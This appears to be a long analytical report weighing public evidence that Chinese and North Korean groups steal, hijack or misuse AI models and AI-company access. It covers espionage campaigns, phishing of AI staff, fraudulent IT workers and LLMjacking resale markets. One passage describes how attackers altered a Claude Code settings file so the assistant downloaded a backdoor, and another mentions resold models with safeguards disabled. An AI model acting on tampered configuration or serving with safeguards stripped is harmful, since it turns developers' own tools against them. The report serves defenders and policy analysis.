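The closest case to the theft of a fine-tuned model involves UNC6508, the China-linked group that Google described in June. Its campaign ran from September 2023 to at least November 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese hackers went undetected in North American research institutions for a year* (2026). Google found the group's malware at several organisations in the United States and Canada. The most complete public account concerns one of them, an American medical research university.

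The group got in through REDCap, a web platform that hospitals and universities use to run research databases and surveys. Google couldn't determine exactly how, but it saw the group probing old, vulnerable versions of REDCap at several targets. Once on the university's server, the hackers explored the network, collected passwords for databases and automated accounts, and installed a small program that let them upload more files.

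Three months later the hackers installed custom malware called INFINITERED, which they hid in REDCap's own system files. One part recorded the usernames and passwords entered on the login page and stored them in REDCap's database until the hackers collected them. Another part received commands through cookies, the small pieces of data that a browser sends with a request, so the commands travelled inside ordinary web traffic. A third part inserted the malware into the new version whenever REDCap was upgraded, so upgrading did not remove it.

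More than a year after breaking in, the hackers used a stolen password to enter an administrator's account. UT Austin's *A hidden hand in the research lab* describes it as a domain administrator account, which normally controls users and computers across an organisation. The hackers then created an email rule of the kind organisations use to stop confidential records from leaving by mistake. The rule, named "Patroit", checked messages for chosen words and forwarded matches to a Gmail account they controlled. It needed no malware on anyone's computer, and researchers could not have stopped it by changing their own passwords. Google noticed misspelled search terms, which suggests that somebody kept the list by hand.

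Accounts differ on how long this lasted. According to UT Austin, the group was inside the university from September 2023 to November 2025, which it describes as more than 14 months, but those dates are 26 months apart. Google gives the same dates for the whole campaign, so the shorter figure may be the one for this university.

SecurityWeek lists AI among the group's search terms, together with drones, research on offensive hacking, naval assets, diplomatic bodies and military command units. The hackers also looked for material on military strategy in the Indo-Pacific, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive adds research on the mosquito-borne virus chikungunya. People at a medical school are unlikely to write to each other about naval assets, so the hackers had probably drawn up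 the list with other victims in mind, or hoped to catch correspondence from researchers elsewhere.

This is strong evidence of state-style espionage, but only fairly weak evidence that the intruders were after AI models. The people who wrote the list wanted to know what American defence researchers were working on, including AI. A keyword filter on email is also a poor way to steal a model. It can catch a draft paper, a grant application, a discussion of training methods or a password, but rarely model weights, because the files are too big to email.

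Google says the group obtained login credentials and set up a filter to forward matching emails. No public account identifies an AI model, training dataset or specific piece of AI research that the group took. Some of the forwarded emails may well have discussed AI, since the filter was set to match such emails. Google notified the victims and disrupted the infrastructure the group was using.

### An open-weight model in somebody else's cloud

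In September Google put more emphasis on AI, describing UNC6508 as a group that specifically targets proprietary AI research. The group's interest in AI may have grown since 2025. Google may also have highlighted the AI part of a collection list that hadn't changed much, because its report was about AI.

The same report also covered the open-weight model that hackers ran on their victims' processors. Google only suspects that UNC6508 was responsible, according to *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026), but Gizmodo attributes it to the group without that qualification. Gizmodo also quotes Google as saying that UNC6508 is "researching vulnerabilities in AI models themselves", which suggests an interest in attacking models as well as using them.

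To set up a large language model in a victim's cloud account, the hackers must have been able to copy large files into it, use suitable machines and keep them running. With that much control, they may also have been able to read the storage where the organisation keeps its own models. If one of these victims had a fine-tuned model in the same account, the hackers could probably have copied it with a few more commands.

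But nobody has said that any of the victims had one, or that the hackers looked. Google describes a loss of computing power. The group's choice of an open-weight model is also weak evidence about what else it had. The model was free and good enough for the work, and a group with stolen frontier weights would have been foolish to leave a copy on a victim's machines, where investigators might find it.

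### How Google's assessment changed

Google's February report said the company had seen no direct attacks on frontier models in 2025 by the state-backed groups it tracks. Seven months later, Google reported that both spies and extortionists were targeting AI research and models. On a quick reading, these statements seem to show that state hackers started attacking frontier models in 2026 after leaving them alone in 2025.

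The two statements differ in scope, though. Google's February statement was about direct attacks on frontier models (the most capable ones) and generative AI products. Its September statement was about AI research and models wherever they were, including at hospitals and military research institutions, which are not AI companies. UNC6508 had been inside research networks throughout 2025, but its activity was consistent with the February statement.

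In February, Google suggested why hackers might leave frontier models alone. Spies used to have to break in to get a company's technology, but when a company sells a model over an API, they can try to copy its abilities through an ordinary account. If that's right, distillation has partly replaced hacking as a way of getting at Claude and Gemini. The explanation doesn't apply to a hospital's diagnostic model or a military laboratory's unpublished research, which have no public API. Anyone who wants those still has to break in, and September's victims were largely organisations of that kind.

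The February finding is decent evidence about Google but weak evidence about its competitors, because Google has no comparable view of OpenAI's or Anthropic's internal networks. Google sees a good deal of what Chinese hackers do with its own products. In late 2025 it watched a group called UNC795 use Gemini several days a week to fix its code, and saw APT31, another Chinese group, ask for test plans against specific American targets. Google should also be able to detect many attacks on Gemini, but monitoring how people use the model might not reveal an attempt to steal its weights, since the thieves would have good reason not to ask Gemini for help.

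In the cases that Infosecurity Magazine and ITmedia describe, extortionists took AI models, while a state-aligned group targeted research. Summaries of the September report have made it sound worse for China than these cases do. CTech, for example, writes that "state-aligned and financially motivated groups" are systematically exfiltrating proprietary models, source code and research, so a reader would reasonably conclude that state-aligned groups have taken models.

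According to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*, Google's November report describes suspected China-linked groups using language models to conduct reconnaissance, research targets and develop attack methods. These activities involve using AI rather than stealing it.

### Phishing the people who build and study AI

Attackers can email the engineers who work with model weights, even when the weights are on guarded servers. In May 2024 the email security company Proofpoint described a small campaign against American AI experts by a sender it called UNK_SweetSpecter. The campaign reached fewer than ten people, who all seemed to have connections to one leading AI organisation. The sender pretended to need technical help with an AI tool and attached a file that would install SugarGh0st, a program for controlling a computer remotely.

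That October, OpenAI said that SweetSpecter, a suspected China-based group, had targeted it by posing as a ChatGPT user with a support problem and emailing employees at their work and personal addresses. OpenAI's filters stopped the messages before they reached work inboxes. The company also found that the group had been using ChatGPT accounts for research and coding, and banned those accounts.

SweetSpecter's attempt on OpenAI is the clearest public case of a suspected Chinese group trying to break into a frontier AI developer. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, it failed. Success would have given the hackers only one employee's computer. To steal model weights, they would still have had to find an account with access to them and copy out a very large file undetected.

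Proofpoint has also followed a China-linked group it calls TA419, which has been phishing people in the AI field, including policy experts, since 2025. Policy experts rarely have access to model weights, but they do have drafts of export rules, notes of private meetings and contacts at AI companies. An email from a known think-tank researcher is also more convincing than one from a stranger asking for help with ChatGPT. A government trying to learn what Washington will restrict next would want access to these mailboxes even if it had no plans to steal a model. The phishing shows interest in AI policy and possibly in AI developers, but it counts as an attempt because no theft has been reported.

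### The 2023 break-in at OpenAI

In early 2023, an intruder entered an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed the company's products and technology, and took details about the design of its AI systems, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*. The intruder isn't believed to have reached training data, algorithms, results or customer data.

This loss was significant even though it didn't include model weights. A frank discussion among engineers about what worked and what failed can save a competitor months of work, but nobody knows how much of this discussion was that useful.

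This break-in shouldn't be counted as an example of Chinese espionage against AI companies, though it often comes up in discussions of the subject. The New York Times, which first reported it in July 2024, said OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. They might have been wrong, since an intruder working for a state would try to look like a private individual. Some people inside the company worried that Chinese hackers could do the same thing, but that was a concern about OpenAI's defences and isn't evidence that China was behind this break-in.

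### What CrowdStrike's percentages count

CrowdStrike's figures on the technology sector are often used in place of evidence that China is stealing AI. For April 2025 to March 2026, CrowdStrike attributes more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions in the sector to China-linked groups. It also attributes 47% of the sector's state-sponsored "hands-on-keyboard" operations to one North Korean group, FAMOUS CHOLLIMA, which gets its members hired under false names. Hands-on-keyboard operations involve a person working inside the victim's systems instead of leaving everything to malware.

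The two shares add up to more than 105%, so they can't be parts of the same total. If they covered the same operations, FAMOUS CHOLLIMA alone would leave at most 53% for China and every other country. The shares measure different kinds of activity, with China the main state threat to technology companies in the first and North Korea in the second.

Both numbers exclude criminals, who carried out 65% of all hands-on-keyboard operations against the sector. State-backed groups can therefore account for at most 35%, and FAMOUS CHOLLIMA for at most about 16%.

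Like the 58%, the North Korean figure doesn't measure thefts of AI. CrowdStrike writes that AI capabilities are "likely a high-value target" for China-linked groups, which it infers from China's wish to be technologically self-sufficient. Its examples also suggest other motives. SUNRISE PANDA targeted the mail systems of technology companies in East and Southeast Asia, which might have given it access to government correspondence. WARP PANDA exploited software flaws to get into North American technology companies and stayed there, but CrowdStrike doesn't say what it was looking for. CrowdStrike also says that China-linked groups target technology companies to gain access to those companies' customers.

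MURKY PANDA shows why that last motive matters to people who keep models in the cloud. During the year, it tried password spraying (trying a few common passwords on many accounts) against more than 340 organisations. Most were American, and technology companies were among the worst affected. CrowdStrike doesn't say how many of the organisations the group got into.

The group also reaches its targets through their suppliers. In August 2025 CrowdStrike described how the group had broken into a company that supplies software over the internet, stolen a secret that the company's application used to log in to customers' cloud accounts, and used it to log in to those accounts. In another case the group used the administrative rights that a reseller of Microsoft's cloud services held over its clients. Poor security at any supplier with access to such an account could expose a fine-tuned model stored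 there, even if the customer had protected its own passwords.

In those cases the group read email. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, reported that Storm-0558, a Chinese group, used a stolen Microsoft signing key in 2023 to read email at 22 organisations, including the US State Department. UNC6508 also took email. Chinese groups have repeatedly got into places from which they might have reached a model, but investigators found them taking email. This could be because governments value email more than models, or because email systems keep good records of who read what, while many organisations have no record of who copied a model file.

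### Grading the cases

The table includes the extortion cases, the OpenAI break-in and the Linwei Ding case because people cite them in the same argument, although the link to the Chinese state is missing or disputed in each.

| Case | Link to China | How far it got | AI material known to be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNC6508 at research bodies, 2023 to 2025 | Google links the group to China | Access to networks, interest in AI | None identified; the email filter included AI |
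| Open-weight model run in victims' clouds | Google suspects UNC6508 | Access to cloud accounts | None identified; computing power only |
| SweetSpecter, 2024 | OpenAI suspects a China-based group | Attempt | None |
| TA419, since 2025 | Proofpoint links the group to China | Attempt | None reported |
| MURKY PANDA's password spraying | CrowdStrike links the group to China | Attempt | None reported |
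| OpenAI's staff forum, 2023 | None known | Reported loss | Details of how its AI systems were designed |
| Extortion cases, 2026 | None known | Reported loss | Models, AI research, code and prompts |
| Linwei Ding, 2022 to 2023 | Founded a Chinese start-up; judge overturned the espionage convictions | Loss proved in court, by an insider | Designs for chips and data centres |

Losses of AI material have been identified only in the cases with the weakest links to the Chinese state. Gekker and colleagues cite Ding's conviction as evidence that states are actively seeking American AI through insiders, but they published in July, a month before the judge overturned the espionage counts. The theft is still good evidence of what an insider can take.

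### How long a theft could stay hidden

None of this rules out a theft that hasn't become public. UNC6508's campaign began in September 2023 and became public 33 months later, in June 2026. OpenAI told its staff and board about the forum break-in in April 2023, and the public learned of it from a newspaper more than a year later. If a Chinese group had copied a model's weights this spring, there would be no particular reason to expect the public to know by December. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore weaker evidence against a theft in 2026 than against one in 2023.

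China-linked hackers may also have breached better-protected networks. In December the New York Times reported that they were suspected of using an AI hacking tool called Artex to breach several US agencies, including networks that the CIA and FBI use. China's embassy denied it, The Straits Times reports. If the suspicion is correct, an AI company may not have been able to keep the same hackers out.

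Some indirect evidence suggests that Chinese labs have not benefited from stolen model weights. According to Anthropic and the US agencies, those labs went to great trouble throughout 2026 to collect answers and hidden reasoning from American models. A lab that had Claude's weights wouldn't have needed to, so DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba almost certainly didn't have the weights of the models they were querying. An intelligence service might have the weights and not share them, for fear that a lab's next release would reveal the theft.

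## What North Korea seeks from AI companies

North Korean hackers who get into a company usually try to steal cryptocurrency, which they can send abroad in minutes, whereas the China-linked groups that investigators have followed most closely took email.

North Korea's interest in AI companies has two plausible explanations. It may want only money, with AI companies serving as well-paying employers or a way to reach somebody's cryptocurrency. Or it may also be collecting AI technology for its weapons and hacking programmes. Thefts of money fit both explanations, so they don't help much in choosing between them. Better evidence that it is collecting technology would be North Koreans making a deliberate effort to copy models, training code or AI designs and keeping them for the state's use.

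### How much money is at stake

North Korean hackers stole at least $1.19 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024 and $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025, according to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025). The team's 11 member governments, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set it up in 2024 after Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN's panel of experts. Most of the nine-month total for 2025 came from a single theft at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The US State Department later put the total for all of 2025 at more than $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026).

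North Korea also earns money from IT workers who do real jobs under false names. The Justice Department, citing a 2022 government advisory, says one worker can earn up to $300,000 a year and that together they bring in hundreds of millions. The monitors found such workers in at least eight countries, including 1,000 to 1,500 in China.

In September 2026 the monitors reported that about 100,000 North Koreans of all trades were working in at least 17 countries. North Korea's foreign ministry replied that these arrangements are "the exercise of legitimate rights" under treaties, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'* (2026). A treaty with Russia or China would not justify using stolen American identities to get jobs at American companies, as North Koreans are accused of doing.

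### How the remote-worker scheme works

One of the best-documented schemes ran from about 2021 to October 2024 and placed workers at more than 100 American companies. Guilty pleas by two of the scheme's American organisers support much of the account below.

The scheme starts with false identities. The organisers and their partners used the identities of more than 80 real Americans, and set up shell companies with websites to make the workers look like staff of ordinary American firms. The monitors also describe a campaign called Wagemole, in which North Koreans use AI tools such as ChatGPT to create false identities and apply for remote jobs. Files that the operators accidentally exposed online included false résumés, scripts for introducing themselves and sample answers to common interview questions.

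The new employer then sends a work laptop to an address in the United States. The person who lives there, known as a laptop host, plugs it in and attaches a device that lets someone abroad control the keyboard, screen and mouse. The computer appears to the employer to be in New Jersey. The hosts in this scheme kept hundreds of these computers in their homes, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*.

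The worker does the job, and the employer pays the salary into an account controlled by the organisers. The organisers keep a share and send much of the rest abroad. This scheme earned more than $5 million, of which six American helpers received nearly $700,000. In April 2026 a judge sentenced the two organisers, Kejia Wang to nine years in prison and Zhenxing Wang to seven years and eight months. *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes similar helpers in Japan, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates.

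### What a hired worker can open

A company gives a new developer an account for its code, and often accounts for its cloud and AI services too. These credentials are genuine, even though the worker got the job by fraud. Security software that looks for malware or stolen passwords may find nothing wrong, so protection depends heavily on hiring checks and on limiting each employee's access. A machine-learning engineer at a small company may be able to read the storage that holds its fine-tuned models, but someone hired to maintain the website usually doesn't need that access.

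In a Georgia case, the Justice Department alleges that workers used this kind of access to steal. Kim Kwang Jin took a job at a blockchain company in Atlanta around December 2020. Prosecutors say that in March 2022, after gaining the company's trust, he changed the code of two programs that controlled its cryptocurrency and sent himself about $740,000. Another member of his team, who worked at a Serbian company, had allegedly stolen about $175,000 the month before. That teammate had also recommended another applicant, who turned out to be a third member of the team.

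Insider theft can bring in far more than wages. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team reports that in March 2024 a developer who was probably North Korean took about $62.5 million from the online game Munchables. That is roughly 12 times what the scheme at 100 companies earned in almost four years. The thief had trouble moving the money and returned nearly all of it. An insider who copied an AI model would still have to find a buyer or persuade the owner to pay, so a worker who only wants money has good reason to prefer a cryptocurrency company.

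### What the 47% means

FAMOUS CHOLLIMA, which places workers like these, accounts for 47% of state-sponsored hands-on-keyboard operations in CrowdStrike's technology figures. An impostor logging on to a work laptop fits the definition of a hands-on-keyboard operation, so CrowdStrike can presumably count the job itself as an intrusion, even if the worker never copies a file.

The 47% figure is good evidence that the hiring scheme is common in the technology industry, at least compared with other state-sponsored operations. It doesn't show how many of the employers develop AI. CrowdStrike mentions AI here as a tool the group uses to improve its false identities, and says the jobs bring in money for North Korea's weapons programmes.

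### The California defence contractor

One victim of the same scheme was a defence contractor in California that develops "artificial intelligence-powered equipment and technologies". This is the closest case in these court records to a theft from an AI company. According to the Justice Department, someone overseas accessed the contractor's laptop and files without authorisation between about 19 January and 2 April 2024. The stolen data included technical information marked as controlled under ITAR, the US rules on exporting military technology.

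The department doesn't name the contractor or mention a model, weights or training data. Technical files from a company that makes AI-powered equipment could just as well describe a motor or a radio as its AI. The two organisers pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit fraud and launder money, which doesn't establish who wanted the data or why. Eight other people charged in the case are still at large.

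This is still the best evidence for the view that North Korea collects AI technology. Its army has obvious uses for such data, and the monitors say Wagemole applicants want corporate secrets as well as wages. But stolen files can also be worth money. The Justice Department says that other North Korean workers have extorted their employers and copied confidential data. The military explanation would become much stronger if the contractor's files later turned up in a North Korean weapons design, and weaker if the contractor received a ransom demand.

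A full list of victims might also show whether North Korea chose employers for their technology, but prosecutors haven't published one. If it did, defence, chip and AI companies should be unusually common among the victims. The Stack reports that one victim was a semiconductor distributor. But there were more than 100 victims, including many Fortune 500 companies, which looks more like workers taking whatever jobs they could get. No worker in these records is identified as an employee of a frontier developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

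### Attacks through developers' tools

Hackers can also reach a company through the software its developers use. A North Korean group that CrowdStrike calls STARDUST CHOLLIMA compromised Axios, a free JavaScript package. Developers download it about 100 million times a week, and CrowdStrike thinks the compromise probably exposed millions of users.

CrowdStrike's announcement doesn't give the group's motive. Some AI companies were probably exposed, because they use common packages like everyone else. A package this widely used is a poor way to single them out, but the compromise doesn't show whether the group was targeting them.

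The target is clearer in Google's November account of a suspected North Korean group it calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE. Reddy's *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (2026) reports that the group broke into several cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe. According to EconoTimes' *Suspected North Korean Group Turned Claude Code Settings Into Malware Route* (2026), the hackers posed as recruiters, invited people to fake video calls and offered them malware disguised as a fix for a technical problem.

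Once inside, the hackers changed a settings file for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, in the victims' code repositories. The next time a developer used the assistant, it downloaded a backdoor. The hackers also labelled some of their access tokens as belonging to Microsoft Copilot, another AI assistant, presumably so that the tokens wouldn't look suspicious.

The hackers in this attack altered files on the customers' side, which didn't require access to Anthropic's computers or Claude's weights, though headlines could easily give the impression that North Korea had hacked Claude. MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE is Google's newer name for UNC1069, according to Bureau of AI's *Suspected North Korean hackers rigged victims' Anthropic Claude Code* (2026). In an earlier report on UNC1069, Google said the group was collecting passwords, browser data and login tokens "to facilitate financial theft".

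Other attacks on developers follow the same pattern. In April and May 2026, a group that is probably North Korean emailed fake job offers and coding tasks to developers at almost 100 organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korean Hackers Use Fake Coding Tasks to Steal Crypto*. One job was for an "agent lead", and one task involved building AI payment agents. The group used AI work as a lure, but its malware looked for cryptocurrency wallets and saved passwords.

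HexagonalRodent, an offshoot of FAMOUS CHOLLIMA, mainly targets individual cryptocurrency developers, who may hold large sums but have no security team. It uses one AI service to build fake company websites and another to write malware, according to Help Net Security's *With AI's help, North Korean hackers stumbled into a near-undetectable attack* (2026). OpenAI said the group made limited use of ChatGPT and that the company's safety systems redirected openly malicious requests.

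A 2025 break-in is a slightly better test, because the hackers gained the kind of cloud access that might have let them copy a model. They tricked a developer at a cryptocurrency company into downloading a file, which the developer moved to a work computer. From there they got into the company's cloud account, took over a powerful automated account and reached the customer database. According to The Hacker News' *UNC4899 Breached Crypto Firm After Developer AirDropped Trojanized File to Work Device* (2026), they reset the passwords of several valuable accounts and stole millions of dollars. Google attributes the theft to the North Korean group UNC4899 with moderate confidence.

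Everything known about that operation is consistent with a financial motive. But it is only weak evidence that the group would have ignored a valuable AI model, because a cryptocurrency company may not have one. A North Korean break-in at a company that holds both cryptocurrency and a valuable model would be a better test.

### Kimsuky runs its own models

Kimsuky is a North Korean espionage group, so money is a less obvious motive for it. In August 2026 the South Korean security firm Genians reported that the group's operators had installed three programs for running downloaded AI models on their own machines: Ollama, GPT4All and Msty. Genians found this in logs from a server the group used to control malware.

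Kimsuky's operators had done more than install GPT4All. Genians found a database that the program creates when a user connects it to a collection of documents, which the model can then search before it answers. Kimsuky steals a lot of documents, and a model that can find the interesting ones would save its analysts time. The operators had also collected software that transcribes recorded speech.

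Genians concluded that Kimsuky was still learning how to build existing AI into its tools. The logs contained saved Korean blog posts and tutorials on subjects such as using a language model in a C# program. Genians found no large training datasets or fine-tuned model files in the logs, and no other sign that the group was training models.

The Next Web's *North Korea's hackers are building their own AI tools* presents this as a strategy for keeping sensitive work away from American providers, which might notice and report it. A local model does offer that advantage, but these operators weren't very strict about avoiding American services. Genians also found them using the AI coding tool Cursor and pasting a question into ChatGPT about turning off a reporting feature in Microsoft's security software. The Indian Express' *North Korean hacking group builds AI tools for cyberattacks* notes that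 nobody could independently verify the findings.

If Genians is right, Kimsuky has little need to steal a hosted model for this kind of work. It can sort documents in private with a free model, and use a stronger one through an ordinary account when privacy matters less. Stolen weights would let it run a strong model in private, which could be useful for serious hacking. But operators who are reading beginners' tutorials probably aren't ready to run a leading model.

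The server belonged to one group, Kimsuky, and North Korea may have more advanced teams. Finding an unreleased model, or a large collection of Claude's hidden reasoning, on a North Korean server would be strong evidence that Kimsuky is not representative.

### What the monitors and South Korea have reported

If North Korea were stealing AI models, the sanctions monitors would be well placed to hear about it, because they receive information from 11 governments and from security firms such as Google's Mandiant. *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025), published by the North Korea specialists 38 North, calls the monitors' 2025 report one of the most comprehensive overviews of the country's cyber activity.

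That report's passage on AI describes North Koreans as users of AI services. Two groups that steal cryptocurrency had obtained ChatGPT accounts, and one had also acquired accounts for the Chinese service DeepSeek. Hackers were using chatbots to write more convincing emails and develop malware. The passage doesn't allege that anyone stole a model. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's next report, *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), is about workers abroad, so it offers little evidence for or against AI theft.

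The 2025 report shows that North Korean hackers steal technology. Andariel, which Google calls APT45, is mainly an espionage group and funds its operations with ransomware. It has broken into technology and defence companies in the United States, South Korea, Israel and the United Arab Emirates, partly to steal proprietary data. If a North Korean group stole an AI model for the state's use, Andariel would be a more likely suspect than the groups that steal cryptocurrency.

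South Korea's intelligence service doesn't appear to have publicly accused the North of stealing an AI model either. This is weak evidence that no theft has occurred, since intelligence services keep much of what they know secret. Public findings from South Korea again concern North Korea's use of AI. For example, Kimsuky sent South Korean targets an image of a military identity card that it had probably made with a generative model, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea-backed hacking group uses AI deepfake to target S. Korean institutions* (2025).

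The public evidence is also skewed towards financial theft. Public ledgers record cryptocurrency transfers, so outside investigators can often trace a theft within hours. Copying a model leaves no public record, and the victim may never notice.

### How the evidence compares with China's

| Type of evidence | China | North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation of American models | US agencies and AI companies have named labs and published counts | No known public accusation |
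| Espionage aimed at AI research | Google says UNC6508 targets it | Theft of defence and technology data, with no AI research identified |
| Attempt to break into a frontier developer | OpenAI reported phishing by a suspected China-based group | None publicly known |
| Theft by an insider | Linwei Ding took designs for AI chips and data centres | Export-controlled data from a contractor that develops AI-powered equipment |
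| Theft of model weights | No public evidence | No public evidence |

The evidence that North Korea wants AI technology is much weaker than the evidence that China does. China faces detailed accusations about AI, and the main dispute is over how far the state is involved. The North Korean state's role in the hacking and the worker scheme is fairly well supported, but the evidence that it wants AI models comes mostly from one contractor's files and from inferences about what a weapons programme might find useful.

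A group that wants only money could still steal an AI model and demand a ransom for it. In 2024, according to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, the North Korean group Moonstone Sleet stole proprietary information from an American aerospace company and demanded 100 bitcoin for its return. The unnamed extortionists in Google's September report did much the same with AI models. Google hasn't linked them to any government, but North Korean hackers already know how to carry out this kind of extortion, and they could profit from stolen weights without having the processors to run the model.

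## Hijacked cloud accounts, resold access and rented chips

Hackers can use a good model without stealing it, by running it on someone else's account or by running a free model on someone else's processors. In September Google called the cost of premium models and fast computing "one of the primary barriers" to attackers' use of AI, Help Net Security reports. Chinese AI companies have a much larger version of the same problem, because US export controls limit which chips they can buy. Both groups may therefore want AI services and processors more than model weights.

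### From a leaked key to a bill

LLMjacking usually starts with a credential that its owner doesn't know is exposed. A programmer might publish code with a key still in it, or download a doctored copy of a popular game that collects keys and login sessions from the computer. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) examines one batch of stolen data that appeared on Telegram in August. It came from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries and contained dozens of working API keys and thousands of live login sessions for technology and AI services. A thief with a live session can skip both the password and the second login check. Kirk works for Okta, which sells protection against this kind of theft, but the data is specific enough to take seriously.

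A key can also become more dangerous after its owner has published it. Google Cloud's keys originally only identified a project for billing, and many ended up in public websites. When a customer enabled Gemini in the same project, those keys began to work for Gemini too, without an explicit warning, according to ThaiCERT's *Thousands of Publicly Exposed Google Cloud API Keys Risk Unauthorized Access*. One customer whose Google Cloud key was stolen reported $82,314 in charges over two days in February, compared with a usual bill of about $180 a month.

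Thieves often test a key before using it heavily. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a group that sent requests too small to set off the victim's alerts. It also reports several cases in which intruders turned on AI services that had been off in the victim's account. A company can therefore receive a large AI bill for an account in which it never used AI.

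Some intruders also want processors. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) describes an intruder who got into a company's cloud account in April with an exposed access token from GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The intruder enabled AI services, started new machines and requested a higher limit on graphics processors. Cloud companies set such limits partly to prevent runaway spending, so a request to raise one is a useful warning if someone at the victim company sees it.

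Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on several incidents that Mandiant, its incident-response business, handled in 2026. In some, fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a day, and at some organisations they reached $1 million in total before the intruders were cut off. In one case, a thief made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim owing nearly $1 million. That is a little under $2 a call, so the people using the stolen access were probably sending long documents or large amounts of code rather than short questions.

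Victims have very little time to react. Business Standard (2026) reports a case from May in which CrowdStrike saw nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. Cancelling the key may not lock intruders out, because some of those described by Mandiant had created extra accounts, including one disguised as an internal tool for reducing bills.

### What stolen access costs

The security company Sysdig says it coined the word "LLMjacking" in May 2024, when it saw thieves using victims' AI services for free. Many thieves now resell the access. Google found that some criminals break into accounts while others run "LLM mixers", which pass customers' requests through a pool of stolen credentials.

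Prices on Russian- and Chinese-language markets ranged from $0.10 to $25 per million tokens, according to IT-Administrator's *Google warnt*. The range is wide partly because some offers are for ordinary access and others are for models with their safeguards disabled. One mixer, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google thinks Jet Night can make a profit at that price only by using stolen keys. The service has outages, probably when victims discover the theft and cancel their keys.

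Other sellers advertise larger discounts. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Financial Times reporting, mentions discounts of up to 97%, and some sellers promise a free replacement if the provider blocks an account. Mitchell reports, however, that average market prices for AI account credentials more than doubled this year.

Cheap access doesn't always come from hijacked accounts. Kirk describes Poison Claude, a service that collects the $100 credits AWS gives new customers and uses them to resell access to Claude. It had nearly 900 active users. AWS bears the cost of this fraud, not another customer. A low price is therefore a good reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show who is paying.

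Most documented cases of LLMjacking are criminal. Google attributes the activity to "a diverse set" of financially motivated groups, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*. CrowdStrike also describes the intruder in its May case as financially motivated. Another marketplace, silver.inc, sold access to more than 30 AI providers, and Pillar Security's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* treats it as a commercial operation. Nobody has publicly tied any of these businesses to the Chinese or North Korean government.

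### Possible links to China and North Korea

The best evidence of a state link is the open-weight model that Google suspects UNC6508 of running in its victims' cloud accounts. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told the Financial Times that state-linked groups as well as criminals install models on hacked servers. His example was a Chinese espionage group that had previously attacked the United States, a description that fits UNC6508. The two reports probably describe the same case, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence.

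Concealment is a more convincing reason than saving money for a government's hackers to steal processors. A government can afford a few processors, and no commercial AI provider sees the prompts that hackers run on stolen ones. Kirk adds that investigators find it much harder to trace an attack that uses somebody else's AI account. Even a well-funded state group might steal access for that reason.

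Cost seems to matter to some Chinese hackers, though. The Straits Times' *China’s hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say* reports that groups affiliated with the Chinese government often use DeepSeek's models, which are cheap to run and have weak safeguards, according to the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5. The firm's researchers haven't seen them use the stronger Kimi K3, which they believe is too expensive for hackers to run. Hijacked processors would remove that obstacle. But TeamT5 says these groups have more than doubled their attacks with cheaper models, so they can evidently do a lot without stealing a large cluster.

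A link to Chinese AI companies is possible but unproven. Google hasn't named the operators who used stolen credentials to help distill its models. Proof would require either request logs from a hijacked account that match a lab's training data or records of payments from the lab to the thief.

Chinese-language markets are even weaker evidence of state involvement. Kirk considers it "highly probable" that people in China are getting around regional blocks on American models. He cites an AI video company that received over 105,000 attempts to open accounts in a month. Some of them used addresses from the Chinese email service QQ, but most of the traffic came from Lebanon, Indonesia and Thailand. Neither a shop's language nor a customer's email address shows that the government is buying, since students, programmers and criminals in China all have reasons to want Claude.

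There is even less evidence about North Korea. Fixed Intel lists it among the countries where people might buy ready-made AI accounts because they can't easily register or pay for their own, but identifies no North Korean buyer. Kirk says buyers pay resellers in cryptocurrency, so investigators could look for payments from wallets they already associate with North Korean hackers. Such payments would show that the hackers were customers, but not that they had broken into the accounts.

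### Renting instead of stealing

Developing large models takes far more computing power than any known LLMjacking victim has lost. Moonshot discussed renting clusters of 8,000 or more of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in European data centres this year, according to Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia vetados* (2026), which cites CNBC. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, 8,000 chips would cost $576,000 a day, so the $1 million that the worst-hit victims lost would pay for less than two days.

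Renting works because the Chinese company never possesses the chips. A cloud company outside China buys them, installs them in its own building and sells time on them over the internet. US rules restricted the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies anywhere in the world, but it was less clear how those rules applied to rented computing. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier government advice that providing computing capacity wasn't subject to export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

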